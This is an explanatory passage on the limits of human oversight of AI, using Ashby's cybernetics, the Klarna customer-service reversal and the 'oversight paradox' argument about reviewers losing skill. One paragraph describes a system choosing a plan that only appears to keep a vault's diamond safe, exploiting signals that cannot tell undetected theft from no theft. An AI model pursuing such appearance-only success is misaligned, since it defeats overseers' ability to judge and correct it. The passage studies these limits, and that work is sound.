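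The paper on the amplifier expresses the limit as a number of signals. One party goes through *N* candidates while another signals "accept" or "reject". In the most efficient case, each signal halves the remaining candidates, so the search takes log₂ *N* signals, or about 20 for a million candidates. It can take far more if somebody has to examine each candidate separately.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 parts with 100 options each. If only the whole answer can be judged, testing every combination would take 100^1000 trials, which no machine could finish. If each part can be judged separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one per second they take a little over a day. Ashby expected many real problems to fall between these extremes.

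The signals also have to carry information about the right distinction. In the vault case, the owners would give the same signal after a night with no theft as after a theft they couldn't detect. Twenty million such signals would not help the system choose a plan that keeps the diamond safe over one that only appears to.

A signal can be accurate and still leave out something that people want. Ashby's machine would stop at the first stable organisation that met his three conditions, and an organisation that conscripted the unemployed into an army might meet all three. The people who wrote the criterion could add a clause against this, but they would first have to foresee the problem or recognise it in the result, as the son had to with his wish.

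Correcting the system may need less variety than this suggests. Suppose it can develop 1,000 different faults. An overseer who had to repair each one differently would need 1,000 responses, but she may be able to fix them all by switching back to last month's version. In Ashby's terms, that one response would turn 1,000 disturbances into the same acceptable outcome. She still has to notice that something is wrong, and last month's version has to be available, still work, and be free of the fault.

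Chin and colleagues describe a company that did reverse course. Klarna replaced much of its customer-service staff with an AI assistant, which reportedly did the work of 700 agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service later got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to hiring people again. Its managers could discover the decline without handling the conversations themselves. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback for whatever they replace.

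The plan depends on people still being able to recognise bad results, and delegation may weaken that ability. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as a system takes over more of the thinking, its reviewer knows the work less well first-hand and catches fewer errors, so better AI could make oversight worse. To show how quickly this is happening, it cites results on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 result was 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% by 2026.

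Those scores measure how well people and AI systems answer questions, not how well people review answers. An expert who could not have answered a question may still recognise a mistake in an answer to it, as with the factors of 8,633. An organisation could test its reviewers directly by planting errors among the system's answers and counting how many they catch, but the count would cover only the kinds of error someone in the organisation knows how to plant.
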